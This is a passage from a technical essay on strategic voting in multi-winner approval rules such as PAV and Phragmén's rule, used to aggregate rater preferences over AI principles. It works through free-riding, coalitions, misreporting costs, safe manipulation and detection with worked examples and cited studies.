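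Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found inconsistent ratings in two collections of human feedback on AI, as they report in *Position*. In one, a person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

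When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent raters also tended to be more permissive, so the errors did not simply cancel out. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked. They report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear cases, which counts against inattention as the explanation. Consistent raters may be stricter partly because someone who rates nearly every request at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore also remove people who are sincerely more permissive. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters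 matters a great deal, but it doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. No one has yet tested whether filtering produces a better reward model.

The theory of strategic voting assumes that each participant has a true set of approved perspectives, so it fits unstable opinions poorly. If someone would approve a principle on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, it's hard to say which ballot is the misreport. Strategyproofness only removes a reason to lie, so it doesn't help in such cases.

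Careless ballots can also have the same effect as strategic ones. In the earlier five-participant election, the last participant won an extra seat under both proportional rules by reporting only d. A rater in a hurry who ticked d and skipped the rest would get the same result by accident.

### Approval Voting and groups

AV protects against false ballots only when participants act alone. Suppose six participants fill two seats and cast the ballots a, b, a, b, cd and cd. Each perspective has two approvals. If ties are broken in the order c, d, a, b, AV selects c and d, and the first four participants get no perspective they approved.

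Now suppose the first participant, who truly approves only a, and the second, who truly approves only b, agree to report ab. Then a and b get three approvals each, c and d get two each, and AV selects ab. Both misreporters gain a seat, as do the two honest participants who share their views.

Neither participant could have done this alone. If only the first participant reports ab, then b has three approvals and wins a seat, but c wins the other on the tie-break. The first participant still gets nothing, while their partner already has b and gains nothing more by keeping the bargain. Two strangers would therefore need some trust for the deal to work, while an organisation that tells its supporters how to vote can arrange it more easily.

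Such deals also work in large elections, where a single ballot almost never matters. Suppose there are 1,000 participants and 20 seats, and a principle needs more than 100 approvals to win a seat under AV. Two campaigns have 60 supporters each, and each supporter approves only their own campaign's principle. Both principles lose, but if the campaigns tell their supporters to approve both, each gets 120 approvals and wins. AV gives sizeable minorities a reason to trade votes by shutting them out. The quota is 50, so any rule that satisfies JR would have given each campaign its seat without the deal.

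Both deals rely on false claims of approval, but a group can sometimes gain just by dropping perspectives its members approve. With two seats, the same tie-break and the ballots abc, abd, cd, cd and ab, every perspective has three approvals and AV selects cd, which gives the first two participants one approved seat each. If the first drops c and the second drops d, AV selects ab and each gets two.

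Under AV, no group of any size can gain by dropping approvals if every member insists on keeping the approved seats they already have. Any change in the committee would replace some perspective x with another, y. No member of the group approves x, since replacing it would take away one of their approved seats, so x keeps all its approvals. Dropping approvals cannot give y any more, so x still ranks ahead of y and keeps its seat.

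## What a small cost of misreporting changes

Peters's theorem treats lying as having no cost, so participants lie whenever it gains them a seat. Real people may feel bad about lying, need time to work out which false ballot would help, or fear a penalty if the developer finds out. We can combine these into a single cost c, which applies whenever a participant's ballot differs from their true approvals. If we measure c in approved seats, a participant who gains one seat by lying has a net gain of 1 − c.

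Because c is measured in seats, it is high for a paid rater who cares little about the outcome and may be close to zero for an advocacy group, even if both dislike lying equally.

### How large the cost must be

Seats come in whole numbers, so a participant who gains anything from a false ballot gains at least one seat. A cost c below 1 never deters a participant who is certain of that gain, and the theorem holds for c = 0.99 as it does for c = 0.

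Nobody can gain more than k seats, so a cost of k makes honesty best under any rule. A lower cost is often enough. New members must come from the m − k perspectives that were left out, so a false ballot can't gain more than m − k seats either. When there is exactly one more perspective than seats, the largest possible gain is 1, so a cost of 1 is enough under any rule. Peters's proof uses only elections of this kind, so it doesn't show what happens at higher costs when there are more perspectives.

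For PAV, an example gives a discouraging answer. Suppose 15 participants fill three seats. Two participants cast each of the ballots ac, ad, bc and bd, five approve only e, and one approves only a. The last participant truly approves c, d and e, but considers leaving e off the ballot. The table shows the PAV scores of the leading committees.

| Committee | Last participant reports cde | Last participant reports cd |
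|---|---|---|
| abe | 15.00 | 14.00 |
| cde | 14.83 | 14.50 |
| ace or ade | 14.50 | 14.00 |

If the last participant votes honestly, PAV selects abe, of which they approve only e. Their false ballot changes the outcome to cde, all of which they approve. They gain two seats by dropping one approval, so a cost of 1 would not have stopped them. The gain is this large because the eight participants with two approvals are equally happy with a and b or with c and d, while a mixture such as a and c leaves two of them with nothing they approve. PAV therefore switches directly from one pair to the other.

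If we replace the two pairs with two rival sets of k − 1 perspectives, a participant can gain k − 1 seats by dropping one approval. Nobody can gain all k seats under PAV, because they would have to start with no approved seats. Their honest ballot would then already give the current committee no points and the committee they want as many points as any ballot can, so no other ballot could make that committee win. PAV therefore needs a misreporting cost equal to the value of k − 1 seats to make honesty best in every election, or 19 seats when the committee has 20. These thresholds are deduced from Peters's theorem and the PAV formula, not taken from published results, and the elections behind them are contrived. Whether some other proportional rule limits every gain to one seat appears to be an open question.

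The cost might instead rise with each approval a participant omits. Some false ballots in Peters's proof omit as many as k − 1 approvals to gain one seat, so the proof still works if each omission costs less than 1/(k − 1) of a seat, or about 5% when there are 20 seats. Above that, the proof no longer applies to every rule, but the 15-participant example shows that participants can still manipulate PAV.

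### Honesty when nothing is at stake

The smallest possible cost only breaks ties, so participants tell the truth unless a lie gets them a better outcome. This does not weaken the theorem, which already counts a false ballot as manipulation only if it benefits the participant who casts it.

Economists have nevertheless proved strong results from this assumption. Dutta and Sen (2012), in *Nash implementation with partially honest individuals*, call such people partially honest. They ask whether a planner can design a procedure whose Nash equilibria all give an outcome the planner wants. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own report while the others keep theirs. With at least three people, one of whom is partially honest, the planner can achieve any goal that satisfies a condition called no veto power, even without knowing who the partially honest person is.

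In Dutta and Sen's procedure, each person reports everyone's preferences, including their own, along with a proposed outcome and a whole number. If everyone, or everyone but one person, submits the same preferences and outcome, and the planner's goal allows that outcome for those preferences, the procedure chooses it. Otherwise, whoever named the highest number picks the outcome.

If everyone tells the same lie, the partially honest person can switch to the truth without changing the outcome, because the others still agree. That person prefers to do so, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If people disagree, almost any of them could choose the outcome by naming a higher number, so their reports are an equilibrium only if at least all but one already get an outcome they like best. The no-veto-power condition requires the planner to accept any such outcome.

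This last requirement is a problem for committee elections. Suppose three participants fill three seats and cast the ballots a, a and bc. The first two care only about a, so the committee abd is as good as any for them, and the no-veto-power condition requires the developer to accept it. Weak efficiency forbids abd because it includes d, which nobody approves, and leaves out c, which has support. AV, PAV and Phragmén's rule all satisfy weak efficiency, so they fail no veto power. That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a similar procedure might still produce PAV's committees.

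Even if it could, this would be much weaker than strategyproofness. Under a strategyproof rule, a rater can vote honestly without considering how others vote. Dutta and Sen assume that participants know one another's preferences, and they state that their results don't bear on the impossibility theorems about strategyproofness. A developer would have to ask each of 1,000 raters to report all 1,000 ballots and rely on them to reach an equilibrium.

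Dutta and Sen also give a procedure in which honesty is strictly best whatever the others report. It works only if everyone is partially honest and the planner can withhold one person's benefits without affecting anyone else's. A planner dividing goods can do this by giving one person nothing. But all participants share the same committee, so the developer can't remove a seat for one of them without removing it for everyone.

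### When the gain is only a chance

So far, participants have known exactly what a false ballot would do. Suppose instead that dropping an approval gains a participant one approved seat with probability q, loses them one with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected gain is q − r seats, so an honest ballot is best whenever q − r is at most c.

If q is 1% and r is 0.2%, for example, the expected gain from lying is 0.8% of a seat. A participant who would pay $50 for another approved seat should value the lie at 40 cents, which is probably less than the trouble of planning it. A cost equivalent to 0.008 of a seat, rather than a whole seat, is therefore enough to keep this participant honest. No cost would be needed if losing a seat mattered five times as much to them as gaining one.

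*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* uses a related measure of risk: of the issues on which free-riding would change a voter's satisfaction, the share on which it would lower it. The corresponding figure here is r/(q + r), or one in six. In that paper's simulations of sequential rules, harmful free-riding was widespread in every setting. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* calls dropping safe if r is zero and q is not.

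In a large election, q is usually small because one ballot matters only when the race is very close. Suppose the last seat will go to one of two perspectives, and each of 1,000 other participants independently supports either one with equal probability. The chance of an exact tie is about 2.5%, and it falls to about 0.25% with 100,000 others because the typical margin grows with the square root of the number of participants. If each person instead has a 52% chance of supporting the first perspective, the chance of a tie is about 1.1% with 1,000 others and practically zero with 100,000. A participant who has no idea how 1,000 others lean, and considers every split equally likely, should put the chance of a tie at 1 in 1,001.

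*A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) proves a similar pattern for the Thiele rules, which include PAV. The chance that two or more committees tie for the win falls exponentially with n if one set of k perspectives is clearly the most popular, and in proportion to 1/√n if popularity is tied at the cut-off. The chance that one ballot could change the result should shrink at similar rates, though such a close race isn't quite the same as an exact tie.

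This result assumes that each participant decides on each perspective independently, so approving one doesn't make them more or less likely to approve another. Participants therefore don't form camps, and Xia shows that when one set of k perspectives is clearly the most popular, different Thiele rules almost always select the same committee. PAV and AV would then almost always agree in the setting where the proof makes PAV look safest, so a developer could simply use AV.

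A large number of voters gives much less protection against misreporting when voters coordinate. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) studies elections in which voters rank the options and one option wins. For many common rules, the chance that a group of B voters out of n can gain by misreporting together grows in proportion to B/√n, until the group is about as large as √n. With 10,000 voters, √n is 100, so a bloc of 1% can have a substantial chance of success, while a single voter has almost none. The result doesn't cover committees, but the same reasoning applies to PAV, where margins in close races also tend to be of the order of √n.

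Such blocs are harder to hold together when their members dislike lying. In the earlier example based on Phragmén's, a minority of 1,000 could win a seat under PAV if just over 200 of its members dropped from their ballots a perspective that everyone approved. If 250 agree to do this, the plan would still work without any one of them, so a member who even slightly dislikes lying would rather vote honestly and let the other 249 lie. If enough of them think this way, the plan fails. An organisation can overcome this by persuading its members that loyalty requires the false ballot, which may also make them mind lying less.

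### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, formalize the idea that each participant's influence fades as the group grows. A rule meets their standard if the expected gain from any false report approaches zero as the number of participants grows, whenever the other reports are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that gives every possible report some chance of occurring. A participant may know roughly how opinion is distributed, but not the actual reports. For any cost of misreporting c above zero and any such distribution, honesty is best for everyone once there are enough participants.

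Azevedo and Budish don't classify PAV, but we can check it against their definition:

- Keep m and k fixed, so that the number of possible committees stays the same as n grows.
- Take any two committees and look at the gap between their PAV scores. Each ballot adds something to the gap, and the amount varies from ballot to ballot, so the gap is spread over a range that grows in proportion to √n.
- One participant can shift this gap only by a fixed amount, which is about seven points at most with 20 seats. The chance that the gap is small enough for this to matter therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.
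- A false ballot gains at most k seats and only matters when some gap is this small, so the expected gain shrinks to zero as well.

PAV is therefore strategyproof in the large. Unlike Xia's result on ties, this argument allows for camps, because the ballots can follow any distribution that gives every possible ballot some chance. But it requires participants to vote independently, so it doesn't allow for blocs.

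Even Chamberlin–Courant, the most manipulable rule in Lackner and Skowron's experiments, passes this test by the same argument, so passing it is weaker evidence for PAV than it seems. Both rules pass because one ballot among many rarely matters, but neither removes the reason to free-ride. As n grows, q and r both shrink, but q can stay larger than r, and then someone with no cost of misreporting should still drop the approval. Azevedo and Budish mention a finer approach by Gabriel Carroll, who compares voting rules by how quickly the largest incentive to manipulate them disappears.

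The definition also doesn't specify how many participants are enough. With 20 seats and 200 draft principles, a great many pairs of committees could be close at once, and 1,000 raters may be far too few to approximate the limit. The result offers no reassurance for 24 organisations casting one ballot each.

The standard has some practical support outside voting. Azevedo and Budish reviewed procedures for running auctions and assigning school places and university courses, and found documented harm from misreporting only in procedures that fail it. The Wharton business school adopted a course-allocation system that meets the standard, and told its students that one person among 1,600 could not influence the prices. According to Azevedo and Budish, administrators had worried about how easily students could manipulate the old system, but did not mind that the new one isn't fully strategyproof.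 A developer using PAV with thousands of independent raters could truthfully tell them something similar.

### How much people dislike lying

Experiments suggest that many people do give up money to be honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies. In the typical task, participants privately roll a die or do something similar, report the result, and get more money for some reports than for others. Researchers can't tell who lied, but they can compare all the reports with what chance would produce. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

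We can't convert this into a value for c, because the gains were in money and nobody has measured what a seat is worth to a rater. Results also vary widely around the average, depending on the person and the situation. *The truth about lies* (2019), a second meta-analysis, covered 44,050 choices in 565 experiments using four kinds of task, and described earlier findings about when people are dishonest as partly contradictory. But if the expected gain from dropping an approval is only 0.8% of a seat, even a weak reluctance to lie could outweigh it.

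People who report a die roll honestly may not report their values honestly. Anyone who misreports a die roll knows that they are lying, but "acceptable" has no definite meaning, so a rater who mildly likes a popular principle can leave it off their ballot and tell themselves that they never felt strongly about it.

Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Someone who claims the best possible die roll may worry about looking like a liar, but a ballot with a single approval looks ordinary. The wish to be seen as honest therefore probably does little to stop voters from dropping an approval, unless the developer can detect the omission.

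Many people may not think of a strategic ballot as a lie. Macmillan's *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, a textbook chapter, compares it to bidding less for a lamp at an auction than it is worth to you, which few would call dishonest. People also misreport their preferences outside the laboratory. Azevedo and Budish describe how some parents in Boston put a less popular school high on their list to improve their chances of a place, and how Harvard business students misreported which courses they wanted. These examples show that reluctance to lie can't be relied on when the stakes are high and the procedure rewards misreporting. They don't show that raters choosing principles for a chatbot would do the same, because raters have much less to gain.

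A developer could try to make dropping an approval feel more like lying. On an ordinary approval ballot, participants can drop an approval by leaving a box empty. If the ballot instead asked for a yes or no on whether each principle is acceptable, they would have to answer no to a principle they find acceptable. This should raise c for people who care about honesty, but no experiment appears to have tested it on approval ballots, and it would do little to deter an organised campaign.

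## What changes when participants do not know the other ballots

A participant who is willing to lie still has to know when a false ballot will help. Peters's theorem assumes this knowledge, but participants rarely see the other ballots. One way to describe their uncertainty is with probabilities. Another is to ask which false ballots a participant who refuses to take any risk could still cast.

A safe manipulation is a false ballot that sometimes helps the participant and never hurts them, whatever the unknown ballots are. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure a rule's resistance to safe manipulation by how many other people's reports someone must know before one exists. They call this number the RAT-degree, short for "risk-avoiding truthfulness". In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, the number is zero. An honest winner pays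 exactly what the item is worth to them and gains nothing, so bidding slightly less can't leave them worse off. In an ordinary election where everyone names one candidate, the number is about half the voters. Until someone knows that many ballots, they can't rule out that abandoning their favourite for a stronger second choice would make the favourite lose. Under a strategyproof rule, no safe manipulation exists even for someone who knows every other report.

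The number describes a manipulator's best case, because one favorable set of known ballots is enough to determine it, even if most sets of the same size would be useless.

Lackner and Skowron's percentages of manipulable elections don't measure how much a participant has to know to lie safely. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, discusses a rule that keeps the status quo unless every voter names the same alternative. When there are at least three options and more voters than options, no rule that treats voters alike, asks each for one option and lets any option win has fewer elections in which somebody could gain by lying. Yet knowing one other vote can be enough to lie safely. A voter who favours one alternative and sees that somebody else has named another, q, knows that their favourite can't win. If they prefer q to the status quo, they can safely name q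 too, since the result will be one or the other.

### How many known ballots make dropping safe under PAV

*Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, by Dael Sinay and Rica Gonen, applies this measure to committees and to dropping. For a drop to be safe, the resulting committee must always contain every truly approved perspective that an honest ballot would have seated. They prove two results about PAV:

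- A participant who knows n/k other ballots, rounded up, can sometimes drop an approval safely and profitably.
- A participant who knows ⌊n/(k+1)⌋ − 1 other ballots or fewer can never drop one safely. (The brackets mean rounding down.)

With 100 participants and ten seats, ten known ballots can be enough and eight never are.

Ten can be enough, for example, when a participant truly approves a and b and knows ten other ballots that each approve only a. Ten ballots are a full quota, so PAV elects a whatever the remaining ballots are, even if the participant leaves a off. Leaving a off can only help b, because among committees that contain a, a ballot for b alone gives those with b an advantage of 1 over those without it, compared with 1/2 from an honest ballot.

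Leaving a popular perspective off a ballot sometimes changes the result in the participant's favor. Suppose a participant approves a and b. The other 89 participants all approve a and the same eight popular perspectives, 48 of them also approve c, and 41 also approve b. Those nine perspectives win seats, leaving one for b or c. Each of the other participants adds 1/10 to the one they support, so c leads by 0.7. An honest ballot adds only 0.5 to b, so c wins, but a ballot for b alone adds 1, so b wins and the participant gets both perspectives they approve.

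Now suppose the participant knows only eight of the other ballots, all of which approve only a. The other 91 participants might all approve b and the same eight popular perspectives, with 81 of them also approving an outsider x and none approving a. The last seat then goes to either a or x. The supporters of x give it 81 × 1/10 = 8.1 points. The known ballots give a 8 points, and an honest ballot from the participant adds 0.5, so a wins the seat with 8.5. If the participant drops a, then a has 8 points and x wins the seat.

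In general, outweighing f known supporters of a takes more than f · k supporters of x, because each supporter of x adds only 1/k. With nine known ballots, x would need 91 supporters but only 90 participants are left, so this construction works for at most eight known ballots. The general proof also covers known ballots that list other perspectives. It computes the committee that would win if only the manipulator and the known participants voted, then sets the unknown ballots so that the dropped perspective falls exactly one approval short.

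The gap between the two results is often smaller than it appears from the formulas. PAV meets the Droop quota, so it also seats a if more than n/(k+1) participants approve only a. The argument for ten known ballots therefore works with ⌊n/(k+1)⌋ + 1 known ballots. Sinay and Gonen don't take this step, but it follows from the swap argument for PAV. With 1,000 participants and 20 seats, 48 known ballots can be enough, rather than 50, but 46 are always too few.

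Either way, a manipulator needs to know roughly one ballot in k, where k is the committee size, so larger committees are easier to exploit. Anthropic's public-input project had 1,002 participants and 95 principles. If it had used PAV, knowing 11 suitable ballots could have been enough. In an election among 24 organisations with eight seats, knowing three would be enough.

### Six participants, two seats

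Sinay and Gonen use a small election to show that the limit of ⌊n/(k+1)⌋ − 1 cannot be raised for every election. Six participants fill two seats from the perspectives a, b and c. Ties go to ab first, then to ac, then to bc. One participant truly approves a and b but considers reporting only b. This participant knows that two other ballots approve only a, and does not know the remaining three. The limit here is ⌊6/3⌋ − 1 = 1, so the general result shows only that one known ballot is too few.

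The participant's main worry is that bc might win, because a would then lose its seat. Before any unknown ballots are counted, the two known ballots and the false ballot give ab 3 points, ac 2 and bc 1. Because bc loses every tie, it must gain more than 2 points on ab and more than 1 on ac, so the two gains must add up to more than 3. An unknown ballot for c alone gains bc 1 point on ab and none on ac, and a ballot for b alone does the reverse. A ballot for both gains it half a point on each, and no other ballot helps. The gains from three unknown ballots therefore add up to at most 3, so bc cannot win and a keeps its seat. As in the larger example, dropping a can only help b against c, so the false ballot is safe.

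The table shows the PAV scores for two of the possible combinations of unknown ballots.

| Unknown ballots | Participant reports ab | Participant reports b |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, c | ab 5.5, ac 6, bc 2: selects ac | ab 5, ac 5, bc 2: selects ab on the tie-break |
| c, c, b | ab 4.5, ac 5, bc 4: selects ac | ab 4, ac 4, bc 4: selects ab on the tie-break |

In both rows, the participant gets only a by voting honestly and both a and b by lying. Knowing two ballots is therefore enough here for the participant to gain by lying.

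The second row also shows that the example depends on the tie-break. If ties went to bc, the false ballot would no longer be safe, because it would elect b but lose a. A developer could draw the tie-breaking order by lottery after the vote, so that the participant could not rule this out. But a third known ballot for a would make the false ballot safe again under any tie-break, so the lottery would help the developer very little.

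### Weights between PAV and Approval Voting

To make safe dropping harder, Sinay and Gonen propose a family of Thiele rules. Under these rules, a participant's j-th approved seat counts d/(j+d−1), where the developer chooses d. With d = 1, the rule is PAV. With d = 2, the weights begin 1, 2/3, 1/2, and with d = 5, they begin 1, 5/6, 5/7. As d grows, every weight approaches 1 and the rule approaches AV.

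They prove two guarantees for d of at least 1:

- If at least dn/k participants all approve some common perspective, at least one of them has an approved seat. This is JR with a quota d times as large.
- Nobody who knows ⌊dn/(k+2d−1)⌋ − 1 other ballots or fewer can drop an approval safely.

Both effects follow from the flatter weights. A participant's tenth approved seat is worth 1/10 under PAV but 5/14 with d = 5. Large groups that already have many seats can therefore win another more easily, which leaves fewer for minorities. It also takes fewer unknown ballots to push out a perspective whose supporters approve nothing else, so a free-rider has to know of more such supporters to feel secure.

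The table gives the figures for 100 participants and ten seats.

| d | Group sure of representation (Sinay and Gonen) | Group sure of representation (closer count) | Known ballots still too few for safe dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 27 | 25 |

The third column is not a published result but comes from tightening the published proof. That proof uses a swap argument, in which a participant's losses from removing each committee member in turn add up to at most d. A participant with r approved seats loses exactly r · d/(r+d−1) in total, and r can't exceed k, so the sum is at most kd/(k+d−1). With this smaller limit, the same argument shows that the rule protects every group of more than dn/(k+2d−1) participants. Choosing d = 5 therefore weakens minority protection much less than the published guarantee suggests, though a group of 20 that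 PAV would protect could still end up with no approved seats.

The formula dn/(k+2d−1) appears in both guarantees because a free-rider can safely drop a perspective once its known supporters can secure the seat without help. The smaller the group that can secure a seat, the fewer ballots a free-rider has to know. Within this family, a developer can't strengthen one guarantee without weakening the other by about the same amount.

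The number of known ballots that is still too few approaches n/2. Sinay and Gonen conjecture that no reasonable rule other than AV can do better. Yoshimura proved a similar ceiling, n/2 rounded up, for rules under which each voter names one option and one option wins. The result applies only to rules that treat voters alike, follow a unanimous vote, and keep the current winner when somebody switches to it. It doesn't cover committees, but it makes the conjecture more believable.

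Moving from PAV to d = 2 looks like a poor trade for most developers. With 1,000 participants and 20 seats, a participant who knows 46 other ballots still knows too few to manipulate the vote under PAV, and d = 2 raises that number to 85. But an ordinary rater doesn't know 46 ballots, and a campaign with 200 members can find out 86 as easily as 48. The change would matter only for participants between these two cases, and every minority of between 48 and 86 people would lose its guarantee of representation.

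### Participants who accept a small risk

All of these results assume that participants refuse to take any risk, which probably makes PAV look safer than it is. In the example with eight known ballots, dropping *a* backfires only if none of the other 91 participants approve *a* and 81 of them approve the same ten perspectives. A participant who has any reason to think that *a* is popular won't worry about that case.

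A rule can pass the test with a very small change, suggested by Hartman and colleagues. With some small probability, the developer could ignore the voting rule, draw one participant at random and follow that person's ballot. In an election where voters name a favourite, every lie then carries some risk, so no manipulation is safe and the rule gets a perfect score. But if the lottery happens 1% of the time and there are 1,000 participants, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being drawn, which would deter almost nobody. They also suggest developing an average-case version of their measure, which would be more informative.

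Delemazure and colleagues suggest, without offering evidence, that people who already have some representation may hesitate to lie for fear of losing it. This is a reasonable guess, and it would usually apply to free-riders, since they drop a perspective they expect to win.

Working out whether a drop is safe can also be hard. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* considers a version of PAV that decides several issues together. Even if a voter knows every ballot and knows that an option will win, finding out whether it would still win without their support is NP-hard. The paper doesn't treat this as a firm barrier, because modern solvers handle many such problems, and a participant who relies on a rough guess doesn't need to solve one.

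The guarantee against safe dropping also does not cover other lies, such as falsely approving a perspective or dropping one while adding another. Nobody has worked out how many ballots would make these lies safe under PAV. Sinay and Gonen's definition of harm includes losing a even if the participant gains b in exchange, so a participant who cares only about the number of approved seats may be willing to cast a false ballot that the definition classifies as unsafe.

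For Phragmén's rule, there appears to be no published figure. Part of the argument for PAV carries over, because Phragmén's rule satisfies JR, so a known quota of participants who approve only *a* secures *a*'s seat. The argument still lacks a proof that dropping *a* can't hurt the participant in some other way. When a rule makes its choices one at a time, changing an early choice can affect all the later ones. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* gives an example for sequential Thiele rules in which a voter pretends to oppose a winning option. The option still wins, and the voter gains one later decision but loses two others.

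This might make dropping riskier under Phragmén's rule than under PAV. But Sinay and Gonen report concurrent work on the Method of Equal Shares, another proportional rule, in which participants pay for seats from equal budgets. Under that rule, knowing a single ballot can be enough to manipulate safely, though the assumptions are slightly different. A developer who prefers Phragmén's rule shouldn't rely on the PAV figures.

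### What participants can find out

In simulations, voters behave differently when they do not know each other's preferences. Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, used reinforcement learning to train artificial voters to get the best committee for themselves. The elections had up to 40 voters and 20 candidates, and used sequential PAV, the Method of Equal Shares or a sequential version of Chamberlin–Courant. When preferences were public, and in elections chosen so that voters could gain by misreporting, they learned to do so, often by withholding approval from their own favourite. When preferences were private, they settled on approving their few favourite candidates. All the committees elected this way satisfied JR, PJR and EJR.

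Even with private preferences, these voters were not fully honest in the sense used for approval ballots. They had rankings with no fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable, and Bürgermeister and colleagues counted any ballot that listed the top of the ranking as truthful. Someone who finds eight principles acceptable but approves only the best three would count as truthful despite leaving out five. The voters approved fewer candidates than would have been best for the group. Requiring each to approve at least 40% as many candidates as there were seats improved total satisfaction in about half of 576 experiments and reduced it in 3%. With 20 seats, the minimum would be eight approvals, so a developer who used this rule with real participants might push those with only three acceptable principles into approving five they reject.

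Real ballots are seldom completely private. A developer that publishes approval totals after each round tells participants which perspectives are likely to win the next one. If participants saw that 90% of them approve a perspective a, most would expect it to win and feel free to drop it from their ballots. Dropping it still isn't safe in the strict sense, because if all 100 participants approve the same ten perspectives and 90 of them also approve a, PAV leaves a out. Publishing complete ballots, even without names, reveals more than totals do, because it shows how many people approve only a.

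Announcing only the winners can also give voters information that helps them vote strategically. Yoshimura describes a result by Arribillaga and colleagues about rules under which each voter names one option. If such a rule is not strategyproof, a voter can sometimes tell from the outcome alone that a particular lie could not have hurt them and might have helped. The voter learns this too late to use it in that vote, but a developer that retrains its model every few months may ask the same people again.

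Repeated rounds also make experiments less risky. A participant can leave principle a off the ballot once, see whether it wins anyway, and restore it next time if it doesn't, so a mistake lasts for one round instead of the life of the model. The danger for the developer is that many participants draw the same conclusion from the same results. If a won comfortably last time and most of its supporters now drop it, it can lose its seat even though nearly everyone wanted it.

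Participants are most likely to learn dozens of ballots through a group they belong to. Members of the same union branch, patients' group or online forum discuss how they will vote, and an organiser may know what most of them want. With 1,000 participants and 20 seats, an organisation could even ask 48 members to approve only a, which secures a's seat under PAV, and tell the others to leave a off their ballots and support something else.

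A developer can make this harder by collecting ballots secretly and all at once, and by withholding the approval totals until the same perspectives are no longer up for a vote. Outsiders couldn't then check the count, so the developer would need an independent auditor. Secret ballots also make promises less reliable, because the 48 members who agreed to approve only *a* might prefer to free-ride on one another, and the organiser can't tell whether they did. Secrecy has this effect only if members can't prove how they voted, so the voting form shouldn't give them a receipt.

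## What changes when misreports can be detected

Secret ballots make it harder for participants to work out which false ballots would benefit them. A developer could also try to detect false ballots, but how much this helps depends on which kind it can detect. A false approval marks a perspective the participant does not accept. An omission leaves off one they do accept, as free-riders do. Peters's proof uses only omissions, so the impossibility still holds if the developer can detect only false approvals.

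Omissions are usually harder to prove than other misreports. Ball and Kattwinkel (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, study pass-or-fail tests and assume that anyone can fail one on purpose. They cite an older example in which a good pianist can play badly but a bad pianist can't play well. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) similarly assumes that AI agents can hide a capability but can't fake one.

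Suppose an organisation may approve a principle about screen readers only if it shows that it has blind members. This stops organisations without blind members from falsely approving the principle. But an organisation that has blind members can withhold the evidence, and its ballot then looks like that of an organisation with no interest in the subject.

Most raters have no such evidence to offer. Someone who claims to accept "give a direct opinion" cannot prove it, so the developer has to infer both kinds of lie from behaviour.

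### If the developer caught every omission

If the developer could catch every omission, participants could only lie by adding approvals. Peters's proof would then fail, and some proportional rules would be safe from the remaining lies. One is Satisfaction Approval Voting (SAV), which *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* credits to Brams and Kilgour. SAV splits each participant's single vote equally among the perspectives they approve, and the k perspectives with the highest totals win.

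SAV meets the theorem's other two conditions, and false approvals never help under it:

- **Weak efficiency.** A perspective that nobody approves scores zero, so it can't beat one with any support.
- **Minimal proportionality.** If n/k participants approve only c, then c scores at least n/k. To keep c out, k other perspectives would need at least n/k each. That would make more than n votes in total, but there are only n.
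- **Safety against false approvals.** A longer ballot splits the vote into smaller parts. This lowers the score of every perspective the participant truly approves by the same amount and raises the scores of the ones they added.

These are deductions from SAV's definition, not published theorems. They show that the conflict depends on omissions, but SAV is a poor choice for a developer. Suppose nine participants choose perspectives for three seats. Three participants approve the same four perspectives, and the other six form three pairs, each approving a different single perspective. The first three make up a full quota, but each of their perspectives scores only 3/4, while each pair's perspective scores 2. The pairs' perspectives take every seat, so SAV fails JR.

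SAV also depends heavily on the developer catching every omission. In an example from the same paper, six participants fill two seats. One approves a and b, three approve only a, one approves only c, and one approves b and c. SAV selects a and c, with 3.5 votes for a, 1.5 for c and 1 for b. If the first participant omits a and reports only b, then b ties with c at 1.5 and wins the second seat on the alphabetical tie-break.

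Chamberlin–Courant meets JR, and participants never gain from false approvals under it either if a fixed order of committees breaks ties. An honest ballot already gives a full point to every committee that contains something the participant approves. A false approval can therefore only raise the scores of committees that contain nothing they truly approve, so if it changes the winner, the new winner is one of these committees. However, the rule does not account for the size of groups, and its tie-break can give a spare seat to a perspective that nobody approves. It appears to be an open question whether a rule that meets PJR can also prevent participants from gaining by false approvals.

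PAV isn't safe. Suppose 23 participants fill three seats. Five participants approve ace, five approve ade, five approve bce, five approve bde, one approves cde, and one approves ce. The last participant truly approves only a but considers reporting ab. The table shows the PAV scores of the leading committees.

| Committee | Last participant reports a | Last participant reports ab |
|---|---|---|
| cde | 33.33 | 33.33 |
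| ace | 33.17 | 33.17 |
| abe | 33.00 | 33.50 |
| bce | 32.17 | 33.17 |

If the last participant votes honestly, PAV selects cde, which contains nothing they approve. If they also claim to approve b, PAV selects abe and they get a. The 20 participants in the four groups of five each approve two members of either committee, so the result depends on the other three participants. Without the last participant, cde leads abe by 1.33 points. Approving a adds 1 point to abe, which is too little to overtake cde, but approving b as well adds another half point, which is enough.

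This contradicts a remark in Peters's paper that adding approvals never helps under PAV. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* also shows that adding approvals can help under sequential PAV.

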